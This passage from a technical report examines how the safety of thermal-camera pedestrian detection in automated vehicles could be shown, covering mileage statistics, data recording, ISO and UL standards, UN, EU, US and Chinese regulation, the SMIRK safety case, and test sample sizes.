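| Pedestrian | 2.03 | 1.5 billion |
| Pedestrian at night on an unlit road | about 0.7 | about 4.4 billion |

If each of Zoox's 105 robotaxis drove 150 miles a day, the fleet would need 47 years to cover the first distance and about 260 years to cover the second.

These figures also assume that the fleet drives on the same mix of roads as everyone else. A robotaxi service that stays on lit city streets could drive 4.4 billion miles and encounter hardly any pedestrians on unlit roads. Counting encounters with pedestrians would be better than counting miles, but nobody knows how many encounters to expect. Jackson and colleagues point out that the United States has no good national data on how far people walk.

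Suppose a fleet drives 272 million miles, a quarter of them at night, and has to brake hard for a pedestrian once every 100,000 miles at night. That gives 680 encounters. If the person has almost the same apparent temperature as the background in 2% of them, only about 14 encounters show how the system handles that condition.

| Part of the record | Amount | Upper bound if nothing has gone wrong |
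|---|---|---|
| All driving | 272 million miles | 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Night driving | 68 million miles | 4.4 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Hard braking for a pedestrian at night | 680 encounters | 0.44% of encounters |
| The same, with almost no thermal contrast | 14 encounters | 19% of encounters |

A record of no pedestrian collisions over 272 million miles would then still be compatible with a system that hits almost one in five pedestrians at thermal crossover. The true numbers could be better or worse, and only the operators have the data to calculate them.

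### Old miles and new software

Few fleets keep the same software long enough to cover such distances. After the November 2024 update, Zoox replaced software across its fleet in at least four more recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns software versions from before 17 April 2025, and the scooter recall followed in May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily. Zoox had updated those vehicles by 19 December. The smoke recall came in July 2026.

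The longest gap between these updates was about seven months. In that time, 105 robotaxis each driving 150 miles a day would cover 3.3 million miles. If there were no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate for that version of the software would be 91 per 100 million miles, more than 80 times the national rate.

Earlier mileage can still count as evidence after some updates. A change to lane keeping, for example, probably doesn't affect the thermal detector. But a new detector, a new conversion to 8 bits or a different rule for combining sensors could change which pedestrians the vehicle detects, and the earlier mileage would then be weak evidence about the new system.

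Operators can still get some evidence from miles driven with older software by running the new software on the recordings. If the previous version found 10,000 pedestrians at night, engineers can check how many of them the new version also finds, and how early. To test a change in the camera's own processing, they need the raw frames, because an 8-bit image already contains the effects of the old processing. If the new software would have braked earlier, the recording after that point no longer shows what would have happened.

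### What a vehicle should record

A useful record would let an engineer reconstruct why the vehicle found or missed a particular person. It would contain:

- the raw 14- or 16-bit thermal frames, with the correction data the camera was using;
- the camera's status, including its temperature, its last calibration and any blockage of the window;
- each sensor's detections and confidence scores before fusion, along with the final decision;
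- the air temperature and humidity, and the apparent temperatures of the person and the background;
- the software version for both the camera and the vehicle.

Storage is manageable if the vehicle keeps only selected periods. Four cameras recording 640 × 480 pixels at 16 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produce about 74 megabytes a second, or 265 gigabytes an hour. Saving the 30 seconds before an event and the 10 seconds after it requires about 3 gigabytes.

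Which events a vehicle records matters more than how much data it saves. A vehicle that saves data only when it detects a pedestrian will never record the pedestrians it misses. It should also save a recording when one sensor detects a person and another does not, when it brakes hard, and when a person intervenes. These triggers still leave out pedestrians whom every sensor missed and the vehicle did not hit. To find them, the operator could save short recordings at random times, with extra samples from warm evenings, fog and rain, and have staff label them.

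Counting near misses would make the record informative much sooner than counting deaths. An operator could count every encounter in which the vehicle first detected a pedestrian too late to stop comfortably, even if the person stepped back in time. In the example above, if the thermal detector were late in 5% of the 680 encounters, the record would contain about 34 cases, probably before anyone had died. Operators could publish these counts by software version, lighting and thermal contrast without releasing the images.

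## What safety standards and vehicle rules require

Different standards cover a frozen image, a pedestrian who does not stand out against a warm wall, and a coat that misleads the detector, although all three can lead to the same crash. Most of these standards specify what a company must analyse and document, but let the company decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

| Failure | Standard | What the company must produce | Performance number |
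|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixel or frozen frame | ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, safety goals, fault analysis and test results | Targets for hardware faults, none for detection |
| Person missed at thermal crossover | ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | List of conditions that cause errors, acceptance criteria, validation results | Set by the company |
| Training images without summer scenes | ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for the data, checks against them, argument that the network is safe | Set by the company |
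| Deliberate heat interference | ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Threat analysis, evidence that defences work, audited management system | None |
| Any of these in a driverless vehicle | UL 4600 | Safety case with independent assessment | Set by the company |

The ISO standards and UL 4600 are generally voluntary, but carmakers often write ISO 26262 into supplier contracts. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it.

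### Faults, and what an ASIL B camera promises

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly someone could be hurt (severity, up to 3), how often the situation arises (exposure, up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (controllability, up to 3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). If no rating is zero, a total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

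If a camera fault disables emergency braking, engineers might rate it 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 2 for controllability because most drivers would brake themselves. The total of 8 gives ASIL B. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so controllability rises to 3 and the same fault becomes ASIL C, or D if the situation is common enough.

A frozen frame is dangerous because it looks like a valid image. The usual safeguard is a counter in each frame, so the receiving computer can reject an image if the counter has not advanced. The company has to show that such checks catch faults in time. For ASIL B, ISO 26262 recommends that at least 90% of the hardware's failure rate be harmless on its own or covered by a safety mechanism, and that dangerous random failures occur less than once in 10 million hours. For ASIL D, the figures are 99% and once in 100 million hours.

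These numbers don't measure how well a working detector performs. Suppose a fleet drives ten million hours and has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours. If it misses 1% of those pedestrians, it will miss 100 people. Over the same period, hardware that only just met the ASIL B target would have about one dangerous failure.

A buyer of Tura, the automotive camera, could easily confuse the two. Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026) launched it on 5 January and claims it is the first thermal camera developed to ASIL B under ISO 26262. Neither the announcement nor the datasheet names an independent assessor. The ASIL B claim covers faults in the camera module. According to the announcement, automatic braking relies on driver-assistance software from Valeo, a car-parts supplier. Teledyne FLIR also offers its own detection software, Prism, but does not extend the ASIL B claim to it.

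The Teledyne FLIR datasheet gives no miss rate, pedestrian detection range or rate of false obstacles. The buyer can choose between 16-bit and 8-bit video, and Lee and colleagues found that this choice can greatly change a detector's results. The camera would keep its rating with either output, even if the detector worked much worse with one of them.

A supplier can develop a part like this for an assumed vehicle, and the carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold. For example, if the camera's design assumes that the vehicle will stop using the image within a tenth of a second of a reported fault, the vehicle's computer must do so. ISO 26262 also allows a designer to meet an ASIL D requirement with two ASIL B parts that are sufficiently independent. The analysis of independence covers shared causes of faults, such as a common power supply, but it does not show that a thermal camera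 and an ordinary one won't both miss the same person in fog.

### Performance limits and training data

At thermal crossover, when a road or wall is as warm as a pedestrian, the detector can miss the person even though every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases. Under the standard, the detector's need for thermal contrast is a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the design or specification. The matching background temperature is a triggering condition, which is a circumstance that turns the weakness into a hazard.

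The company has to look for triggering conditions, reduce the risk by changing the design or restricting where and when the system operates, and test for the risk that remains. It must also search for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of, usually through long periods of varied driving, and keep watching for them after the vehicle is on sale.

ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion but does not supply one. A company might accept late detection of at most one pedestrian in 1,000 when the contrast is below 1 °C. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 such encounters without a late detection. Another company could choose one in 100 and need only about 300. Both could comply with the standard if they justified their choice, so a claim of compliance means little unless the company also publishes its criterion.

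ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the neural network itself. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international agreement than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the company to specify what the training and test data should contain, check that they contain it, and explain why they are adequate for the vehicle's intended conditions.

The detectors trained on February images in Aalborg did much worse in April, which shows why this is needed. A data specification could require images from every month in which the vehicle will operate, or a set number of people at each level of thermal contrast. It should also require labels for people at crossover, whom annotators can easily miss. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set the number of images or an acceptable miss rate.

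The same faulty image can fall under different standards depending on its cause. If a corrupted correction table leaves a dark patch in the image, that is a fault under ISO 26262. If the patch appears because the car has followed a lorry's hot exhaust for several minutes, the software has worked as designed, and ISO 21448 applies. If someone created the patch on purpose, it is a security problem. Separate teams often do these analyses, so a carmaker needs someone to check that no case is missed because each team assumed another was handling it.

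### Deliberate interference

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis, in which engineers identify ways to attack the vehicle, then rate each attack's harm and feasibility. One common method rates feasibility by the time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need. The company then reduces, avoids or shares the risk, or accepts it and states why.

There is little agreed basis for rating thermal attacks in this way. Aaryan and Zhou surveyed three experiments with physical heat and judged all three attacks highly deployable, but their list of open problems includes threat analysis suitable for use in standards. Bhupathiraju and colleagues did not test tracking or braking, so an engineer rating the attack they studied still has to estimate how often it would cause a collision.

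UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval. A carmaker needs a certificate for its security management system, valid for up to three years, and must then show that it has assessed and treated the risks for each type of vehicle. The regulation's example threats include changing what a sensor measures, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Aiming a heat source at a thermal camera seems to be a similar threat.

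It is less clear whether a patterned coat counts as a cybersecurity threat, because the wearer does not touch the vehicle or interfere with its electronics. ISO 21448 excludes such threats, so a safety team could leave the coat to the security team, which might decide that clothing is not a cyberattack. The blank board in the 2021 experiment partly addresses this problem, because it gives the safety team a reason to test people carrying large objects regardless of who takes responsibility for the coat.

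### The overall argument under UL 4600

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it remotely. The company must consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes, have an independent assessor examine the safety case, and define measurements that would reveal if any of its claims were wrong once the vehicle is in service. One such measurement could be the rate of late pedestrian detections on warm evenings.

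UL 4600 does not prescribe a road test, a type of sensor or a maximum crash rate. An assessor can find that a company has argued its safety case properly and still disagree with how much risk the company accepts.

### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two closely matched sets of rules for automated driving. One is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. Each country that voted for it decides through its own legal process how to adopt it. The other is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU countries, Japan and the United Kingdom, recognise one another's approvals.

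Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a different timeline, saying the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the article was published.

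Both sets of rules are based on a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft of the global regulation, describes audited safety management, evidence from simulation and from track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. The draft's requirements were broad, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". It set no quantitative performance requirements and did not mandate any technology.

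UN News also reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver. This benchmark is vague, but it is demanding when applied to thermal attacks. A competent driver would not overlook a nearby person because of warm patches on a coat, or brake for a pedestrian that exists only as a calibration trace. A manufacturer whose vehicle did either would struggle to argue that the vehicle met the benchmark.

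Manufacturers must also describe the operational design domain (ODD). The conditions Sidley lists include weather and lighting but not thermal contrast. A vehicle could therefore operate in approved weather and lighting while the road is as warm as the pedestrian. The manufacturer could add a limit on road temperature, which the thermal camera can estimate, but contrast also depends on the pedestrian's clothing, which the camera cannot measure before it detects the pedestrian.

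The final amendments to the global regulation require recording visual images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. These images would help an investigator see what happened, but they would not replace the raw thermal frames.

Work on the next version of the rules has begun. GlobalAutoRegs records that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed further discussion of how to test a safety case and generate evidence for it. The Commission also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Thermal crossover could cause such a failure, because a hot evening can affect every vehicle in a city at the same time. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

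### The European Union and the AI Act

The EU approves automated vehicles before sale under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) added technical specifications for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver.

The 2022 regulation contains a rare performance number. Its indicative target, which a company could aim for, is no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. A fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence from driving alone. The 105 robotaxis in Zoox's smoke recall, each driving ten hours a day, would take 78 years to drive that many hours. The target covers all deaths, so it does not limit how many pedestrians a thermal detector may miss.

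The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply most of its requirements for high-risk systems directly to vehicles that need type approval. Instead, it requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes new technical rules under the vehicle laws. These requirements cover the quality of training data, accuracy and robustness, and they explicitly mention adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

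A carmaker therefore does not have to run a separate AI Act assessment for its pedestrian detector, which avoids two overlapping approvals. Protection against adversarial patterns then depends on what the Commission puts into the vehicle rules, and the Act does not require those rules to include a thermal test.

### The United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts afterwards if it finds a defect. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) confirms that it began work on performance requirements for automated driving on 10 March 2026. A federal standard must be practicable and objective, and a manufacturer must be able to tell from the test procedure whether its vehicle will pass.

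The first performance standards will take time. In July NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for them. It is also rewriting its 2017 guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and testing methods among the possible chapters. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. The United States voted for the UN's global regulation, but Sidley considers the country almost certain not to copy the text into its own law.

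On 30 July 2026 NHTSA also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year commercially for two years (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Zoox needed this exemption to omit equipment designed for a human driver. Its vehicle does not meet parts of eight federal standards, which the U.S. Department of Transportation says cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. No federal standard required Zoox to show how well its thermal cameras detect pedestrians.

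Under the exemption, NHTSA can set operating conditions for the vehicles and change them as the technology develops, so it could ask for evidence from warm evenings before allowing Zoox to expand. The published summary does not mention such a condition.

For vehicles already on the road, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. It received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on reports about these systems and driver assistance had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

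Recalls can cover performance limits as well as broken parts. According to Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 describing driverless cars' failures around emergency scenes, including failures to respond to smoke, as a "functional insufficiency", a term ISO 21448 also uses. NHTSA could presumably treat repeated failures at thermal crossover in the same way, but only after someone had noticed them.

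### China

China voted for the UN's global regulation. In January 2026, China said it would base its national standard on the regulation's structure, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles*. UN Regulations 155 and 185 do not bind China because it has not joined the 1958 agreement.

China also controls access through permits. A national pilot launched in November 2023 assesses individual vehicle models before they may use automated driving on public roads, and cities issue permits for robotaxis. The mandatory cybersecurity standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. It serves a similar purpose to UN Regulation 155 but has more detailed technical tests.

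### The missing thermal tests

None of the standards and regulations above requires a test at thermal crossover, a test with a very hot object in view, or a minimum resistance to adversarial patterns. Their broad requirements to find and reduce risks should lead a careful company to run such tests, but a less careful company could overlook them, and an assessor who did not know about crossover might not notice the omission.

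The American standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, does not require a heated dummy, as 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* confirms. The company, which sells heated dummies and has an interest in promoting them, says future ISO revisions may add thermal requirements. Consumer rating programmes such as Euro NCAP could adopt a thermal test sooner, since they don't need a change in the law.

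### Should rules name the sensor?

NHTSA's old standards show the problem with rules that assume particular hardware. The agency says in a Federal Register notice (2026) that many contain detailed requirements suited to vehicles of the 1970s or 1980s. Zoox had to seek an exemption from rules on windscreen wipers for a vehicle that has no driver. A rule requiring a thermal camera could become outdated in the same way, and it would make carmakers buy one even if radar and better ordinary cameras worked as well. A production car avoided every dummy in NHTSA's 2023 pedestrian tests, which supports the case against such a rule.

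NHTSA has proposed dropping the wiper and defrosting standards for automated vehicles without manual controls, because those standards protect a driver's view. But cameras behind a windscreen and thermal cameras behind an infrared window also need a clear view. A sensor-neutral replacement would require the vehicle to keep detecting pedestrians, or to stop safely, when dirt or ice builds up.

The argument for sensor-specific tests is that every test suits some sensors better than others. Darkness hinders an ordinary camera but barely affects a thermal one, which has more difficulty with a warm road. If the official test includes only a dark road, a car that relies heavily on its thermal camera can pass without being tested on a warm road, where it is weakest. If the test uses an unheated dummy, the same car can fail even though it would have stopped for a person.

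A regulator could resolve much of this by applying the same pass mark to every car and choosing test conditions that are hard for each type of sensor. Every car would have to avoid a dummy whose surface is within 1 °C of the background, and another dummy that crosses near a hot exhaust. These tests would be no harder than the ordinary ones for a car without a thermal camera, so the rule would not favour either technology.

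A test procedure would have to specify the temperature match as a difference in apparent temperature, measured just before each run. The laboratory could adjust the dummy's heating as the road cools, but someone would first have to show that different laboratories get the same results.

Adversarial patterns are harder to put into a rule. If the pattern were published, manufacturers could train a detector to resist it, and that detector might still fail against a different one. An approval authority in Europe could ask an independent laboratory to design new patterns for each detector. An American standard could hardly require this, because manufacturers must be able to check in advance whether they comply. It could instead specify a test with a dummy partly covered by a plain board of fixed size, which would be objective and repeatable.

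## A safety case for a thermal pedestrian detector

The rules do not specify thermal tests, so a company that wants a car to brake based on a thermal camera's output has to decide for itself what to claim and how to prove it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car brakes in time for a pedestrian in a winter coat". Evidence can be a test report, an analysis or a driving record. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. For example, 300 successful runs with a heated dummy support a claim about people only if the dummy's surface temperatures resemble a person's.

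Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains how a top claim branches into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The diagram makes missing evidence easy to spot, but it does not measure how convincing the whole argument is. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) points out the limits of existing methods for combining evidence into one degree of confidence.

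The best-known method for components that learn from data is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It has six stages:

1. Scope: decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Requirements: turn them into properties that engineers can measure in the network's output.
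3. Data: specify, collect and check separate sets of data for development, internal tests and final verification.
4. Learning: train the network and test it internally.
5. Verification: test it on data that had no influence on its training.
6. Deployment: install it in the whole system and test that system in its intended conditions.

At the end of each stage, the developer adds a section to the argument, and may have to return to an earlier stage if the results are bad. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, the system must identify pedestrians in their correct position when the car is 50 m from a crossing. To meet this requirement, the network must not produce any bounding box more than 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

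AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. With a thermal camera, non-uniformity correction and equalization happen before the image reaches the network, so a developer who defined the learned component as the network alone could complete all six stages without testing how a hot exhaust affects the image.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the most useful public precedent, the safety case for a pedestrian braking system built for a driving simulator. SMIRK uses an ordinary camera and a radar. When the radar calculates that the car will hit an object within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. An anomaly filter then rejects anything that looks unlike the training images.

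SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Even so, the safety case needed all 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

The team identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It may also brake for nothing, which the team calls ghost braking. The driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking, which can also be fatal, so the requirements limit both kinds of error. Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images showing pedestrian models that were not in the training data.

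| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as scored | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The filter solved that problem but made misses within 50 m almost 18 times as frequent. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss. They judged the results against a limit of 3%, and 2.3% of sequences failed.

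The filter caused 2,762 additional misses, and 2,546 (92%) involved the only man in the verification images, a construction worker. The training images included men in casual and business clothes but no construction workers, so the filter probably treated his unfamiliar appearance as an anomaly. In the complete system, the filter never reverses a rejection, so one error can leave a person undetected for the rest of the encounter. A similar filter trained on winter thermal images might reject a pedestrian who appears darker than a hot road.

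The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. It braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away. The car was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s. The car and pedestrian would have met after about a second, and half a second of hard braking should have reduced the car's speed by about 4 m/s. The paper does not explain why the speed fell so little.

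SMIRK also ignored all 13 simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, that crossed its path. It passed a second round of scenarios in which the team randomly varied the settings by up to 10%.

Borg and colleagues ran every test in a simulator, excluded deliberate attacks and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only what a programmer adds, so they included few objects that the detector could mistake for a person. SMIRK is a good model for organising a safety case, but it provides no evidence that a real car would stop for a pedestrian.

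### Later work on perception

German industry worked on the same problem on a much larger scale. Volkswagen led KI-Absicherung ("AI assurance"), a project with 24 partners and a budget of €41 million that ran from July 2019 to June 2022, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. Its test case was pedestrian detection in single frames from an ordinary camera or lidar (Schwalbe, 2023, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*).

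The project's main product was an agreed method for building a safety argument from evidence. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* explains that current networks still did not meet usual safety expectations, such as a detection rate above 99%, and that a single average could hide their weak points. One remedy it suggests is to limit the claim, for example to people who are between 50 and 250 cm tall, 3 to 50 m away and less than half hidden. Such limits make the claim easier to prove, but they may exclude a child behind a parked car. The safety case then has to show what protects that child.

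A successor project, Safe AI Engineering, runs from March 2025 to February 2028. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*, the project aims to develop a safety argument that covers a pedestrian detector's whole life, including monitoring while it is in use.

Newer safety cases calculate crash rates from perception error rates. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a misperception rate of 0.23, assumes that the relevant driving situation arises every 500 m, and cautiously assumes that every hazardous misperception causes a crash. If the three factors simply multiply, there is about one crash in 2,000 frames, or one every three minutes at ten frames a second. No regulator would accept that rate, but the calculation shows which figures the developer has to improve or justify.

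The same calculation omits two of the ten sets of conditions because the ODD excludes them. Excluding a difficult condition improves the calculated result, but it makes the road safer only if the vehicle can recognise that condition and respond to it.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies a safety-case pattern to the object detector of a self-parking car and links the pattern to data from the system in operation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends such patterns to a newer kind of AI driving system and lists SMIRK among its predecessors.

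### An illustration for night braking

The rest of this section builds an illustrative safety case for a thermal camera, and its limits are not recommendations. The car has a driver and a system that uses a thermal camera, an ordinary camera and a radar to brake for pedestrians at night at up to 60 km/h. An encounter counts if the pedestrian is in view early enough for the car to stop. The system fails if it has not requested braking by the last point at which the car could stop in time.

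The ODD has six conditions:

- contrast above 4 °C in clear air;
- contrast of 1 to 4 °C in clear air;
- contrast below 1 °C, where the other sensors have to compensate;
- fog or heavy rain;
- a very hot object in view;
- a pedestrian who is partly hidden or carrying something large.

If the company cannot prove the claim for contrast below 1 °C, it has to exclude that condition using something the car can measure before it detects a pedestrian. It could exclude nights when most of the road and walls are between 24 and 34 °C, roughly the range of light clothing and skin in warm weather. The safety case should then state how many hours of night driving this removes, because those hours need another form of protection.

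| Claim | Test | Measure | Pass rule | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the limits of its ODD | Drive into warm streets and fog | Share of crossings recognised within 10 seconds | 300 crossings, none missed | The car still relies on the thermal camera when road and walls are at 30 °C |
| The car notices camera faults | Inject frozen frames, dead rows, corrupted correction tables and blocked windows | Share reported before the next braking decision | 3,000 faults of each kind, none missed | The detector processes a frozen image as live |
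| Detection is good enough in each condition | Staged and recorded encounters, sorted by condition | Late or missing braking requests | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 in each condition, with 95% confidence | One condition exceeds the limit, even if the average does not |
| Hot objects neither hide nor create pedestrians | The same scenes with and without a hot object | Detection distance and false pedestrians | 3,000 pairs, no late detection and no braking for a false pedestrian | The car finds a person in time only without the hot object |
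| An attacker within a stated budget cannot prevent or trigger braking | Attacks by independent teams | Attacks that work repeatedly | None | One repeatable success within the budget |
| Fusion and brakes turn a detection into a stop | Track runs with one sensor disturbed at a time | Contact with the dummy | 300 runs per set-up, no contact | A blank visible image overrules a correct thermal detection |
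| Unnecessary braking is rare | Normal night driving with the brakes disconnected from the software | Requests for hard braking without cause | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours, with 95% confidence | Repeated requests for the same kind of object |
| The company notices problems after release | Staff review random recordings and near misses | Late detections per encounter | Fewer than three in any 5,000 encounters | Someone outside the company finds a pattern first |

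The 3,000 faults or pairs can show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the 300 track runs can show only that it is below 1 in 100. The track runs test whether the parts work together, but they do not prove that the complete car meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. The safety case should list this as a gap.

The safety case must also justify the limit. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how a company can choose a benchmark, derive an acceptable level of risk from it and turn that into tests with pass and fail criteria. At a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, a million cars that each have one such encounter a year would fail to request braking in time about 100 times a year. Some drivers would brake themselves, but how many depends on how closely they are still watching the road.

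### How many encounters the claims need

By the zero-failure bound, showing that the detector fails in at most one of 10,000 encounters requires about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure. Showing this separately in six conditions requires about 180,000, which would take more than 12 years at 40 track runs a night.

Pooling the conditions would not help. If 2% of 30,000 mixed encounters had very low contrast, those 600 encounters could show at best that the failure rate at very low contrast is below 0.5%, a bound 50 times the limit.

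Proving that the system meets the limit separately in each of six conditions, at 95% confidence each, also leaves more than a 5% risk of error overall. If the system were just over the limit in all six conditions, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could be as high as 30%. To keep the overall risk to 5%, the company would need about 48,000 failure-free encounters per condition, or 287,000 in total.

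A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000 in every condition, a tenth of the maximum allowed. The next table shows the chance that such a system passes all six tests, each at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed per condition | Encounters per condition | Total | Chance that the good system passes all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 180,000 | 17% |
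| 1 | 47,400 | 284,000 | 60% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 378,000 | 85% |

The company has to choose the row before testing starts. If it begins with the first row and moves down after each failure, a bad system gets several chances to pass.

Counting each combination of person, clothing, place and evening as one sample would be fairer than counting every encounter, because repeated encounters with the same ten volunteers on the same road would not be independent.

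### What thermal simulation can add

Nobody will stage 180,000 real encounters for one software version, so a company will want to simulate most of them. Simulation is excellent at finding failures. SMIRK's test settings allowed 2,430 combinations for pedestrians, and the team chose 25 scenarios to cover every pair of settings. That selection can miss a failure that needs three circumstances at once, such as a warm road, a thin shirt and a nearby exhaust, but a computer could run all 2,430 combinations overnight.

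It is much harder to use simulation to prove that failures are rare. A thermal simulator has to reproduce a long chain of physical effects and processing, and each link needs its own check:

- Surface temperatures: engineers should measure real roads, walls and clothing throughout an evening and compare them with the simulated values. A simulator that is wrong by 1 °C cannot represent a contrast of 0.5 °C.
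- Radiation: the model needs the emissivity of each surface, reflections from the sky and buildings, and the effect of fog and rain.
- Sensor: noise, blur and drift should match recordings from the actual camera, including its warm-up after a cold start.
- Processing: the simulated raw frames should pass through the manufacturer's own correction and equalization software, because an imitation may lack the weaknesses under test.

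After that, the company has to compare the complete simulation with reality by staging encounters on a track and reproducing each one in the simulator. If the two agree on the outcome in 300 matched encounters, the real car could still fail in up to 1% of the encounters that the simulated car passes. Adding 180,000 simulated encounters without a failure does not change this, so the combined evidence supports a limit of about 1 in 100. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take the 30,000 real encounters per condition that the simulation was supposed to replace.

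Comparing detection distances instead of outcomes gives more information per run. If the real car detects people on average 1 m later than the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 3 m, a simulated detection 15 m before the last possible braking point leaves a comfortable margin. But the rare failures that matter most may come from something the simulator does not contain. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that two simulators running very similar scenarios could give considerably different results.

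Reducing one pedestrian's contrast in real raw frames takes less work, because the company has to validate only that change. The method tests detection but not braking.

### Deliberate attacks

Random tests can estimate how often the detector fails by chance, but an attacker does not choose clothing at random. Suppose one clothing pattern in ten million hides its wearer from the detector. A test with 30,000 random patterns would have a 99.7% chance of finding no such pattern. An attacker who found one by searching could use it every time.

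The company therefore has to look for the worst case. Its testers should use adaptive attacks, which take the detector's defences into account. Finding an attack proves that a weakness exists, but finding none shows only that the search failed. A certified defence can support a stronger claim, but only within its stated limits.

The claim must also state what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Aaryan and Zhou assume a physical attacker who can place or wear heat sources within range of the camera but cannot alter its firmware or the detector's weights. A safety case would add limits on the attacker's knowledge, preparation time and number of attempts, on how much of a person's body they may cover, and on how close to the car they may be. Without such limits the claim cannot be proved, because a large enough screen can hide anyone from the camera.

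Independent red teams, groups of specialists whom the company hires to break the system, should do this work, and their pay should not depend on the result. If they find no attack, the test would support a statement such as "two teams with full knowledge of the detector each spent 60 working days and found no attack within the budget". This statement describes the effort that failed and should not be converted into a probability, because a third team might find an attack in a week.

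Two teams working separately can also give a rough idea of how much they have overlooked. The SMIRK project used a similar method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many problems remained after reviewers had inspected its documents. If one team finds a weaknesses, the other finds b, and c appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a · b / c

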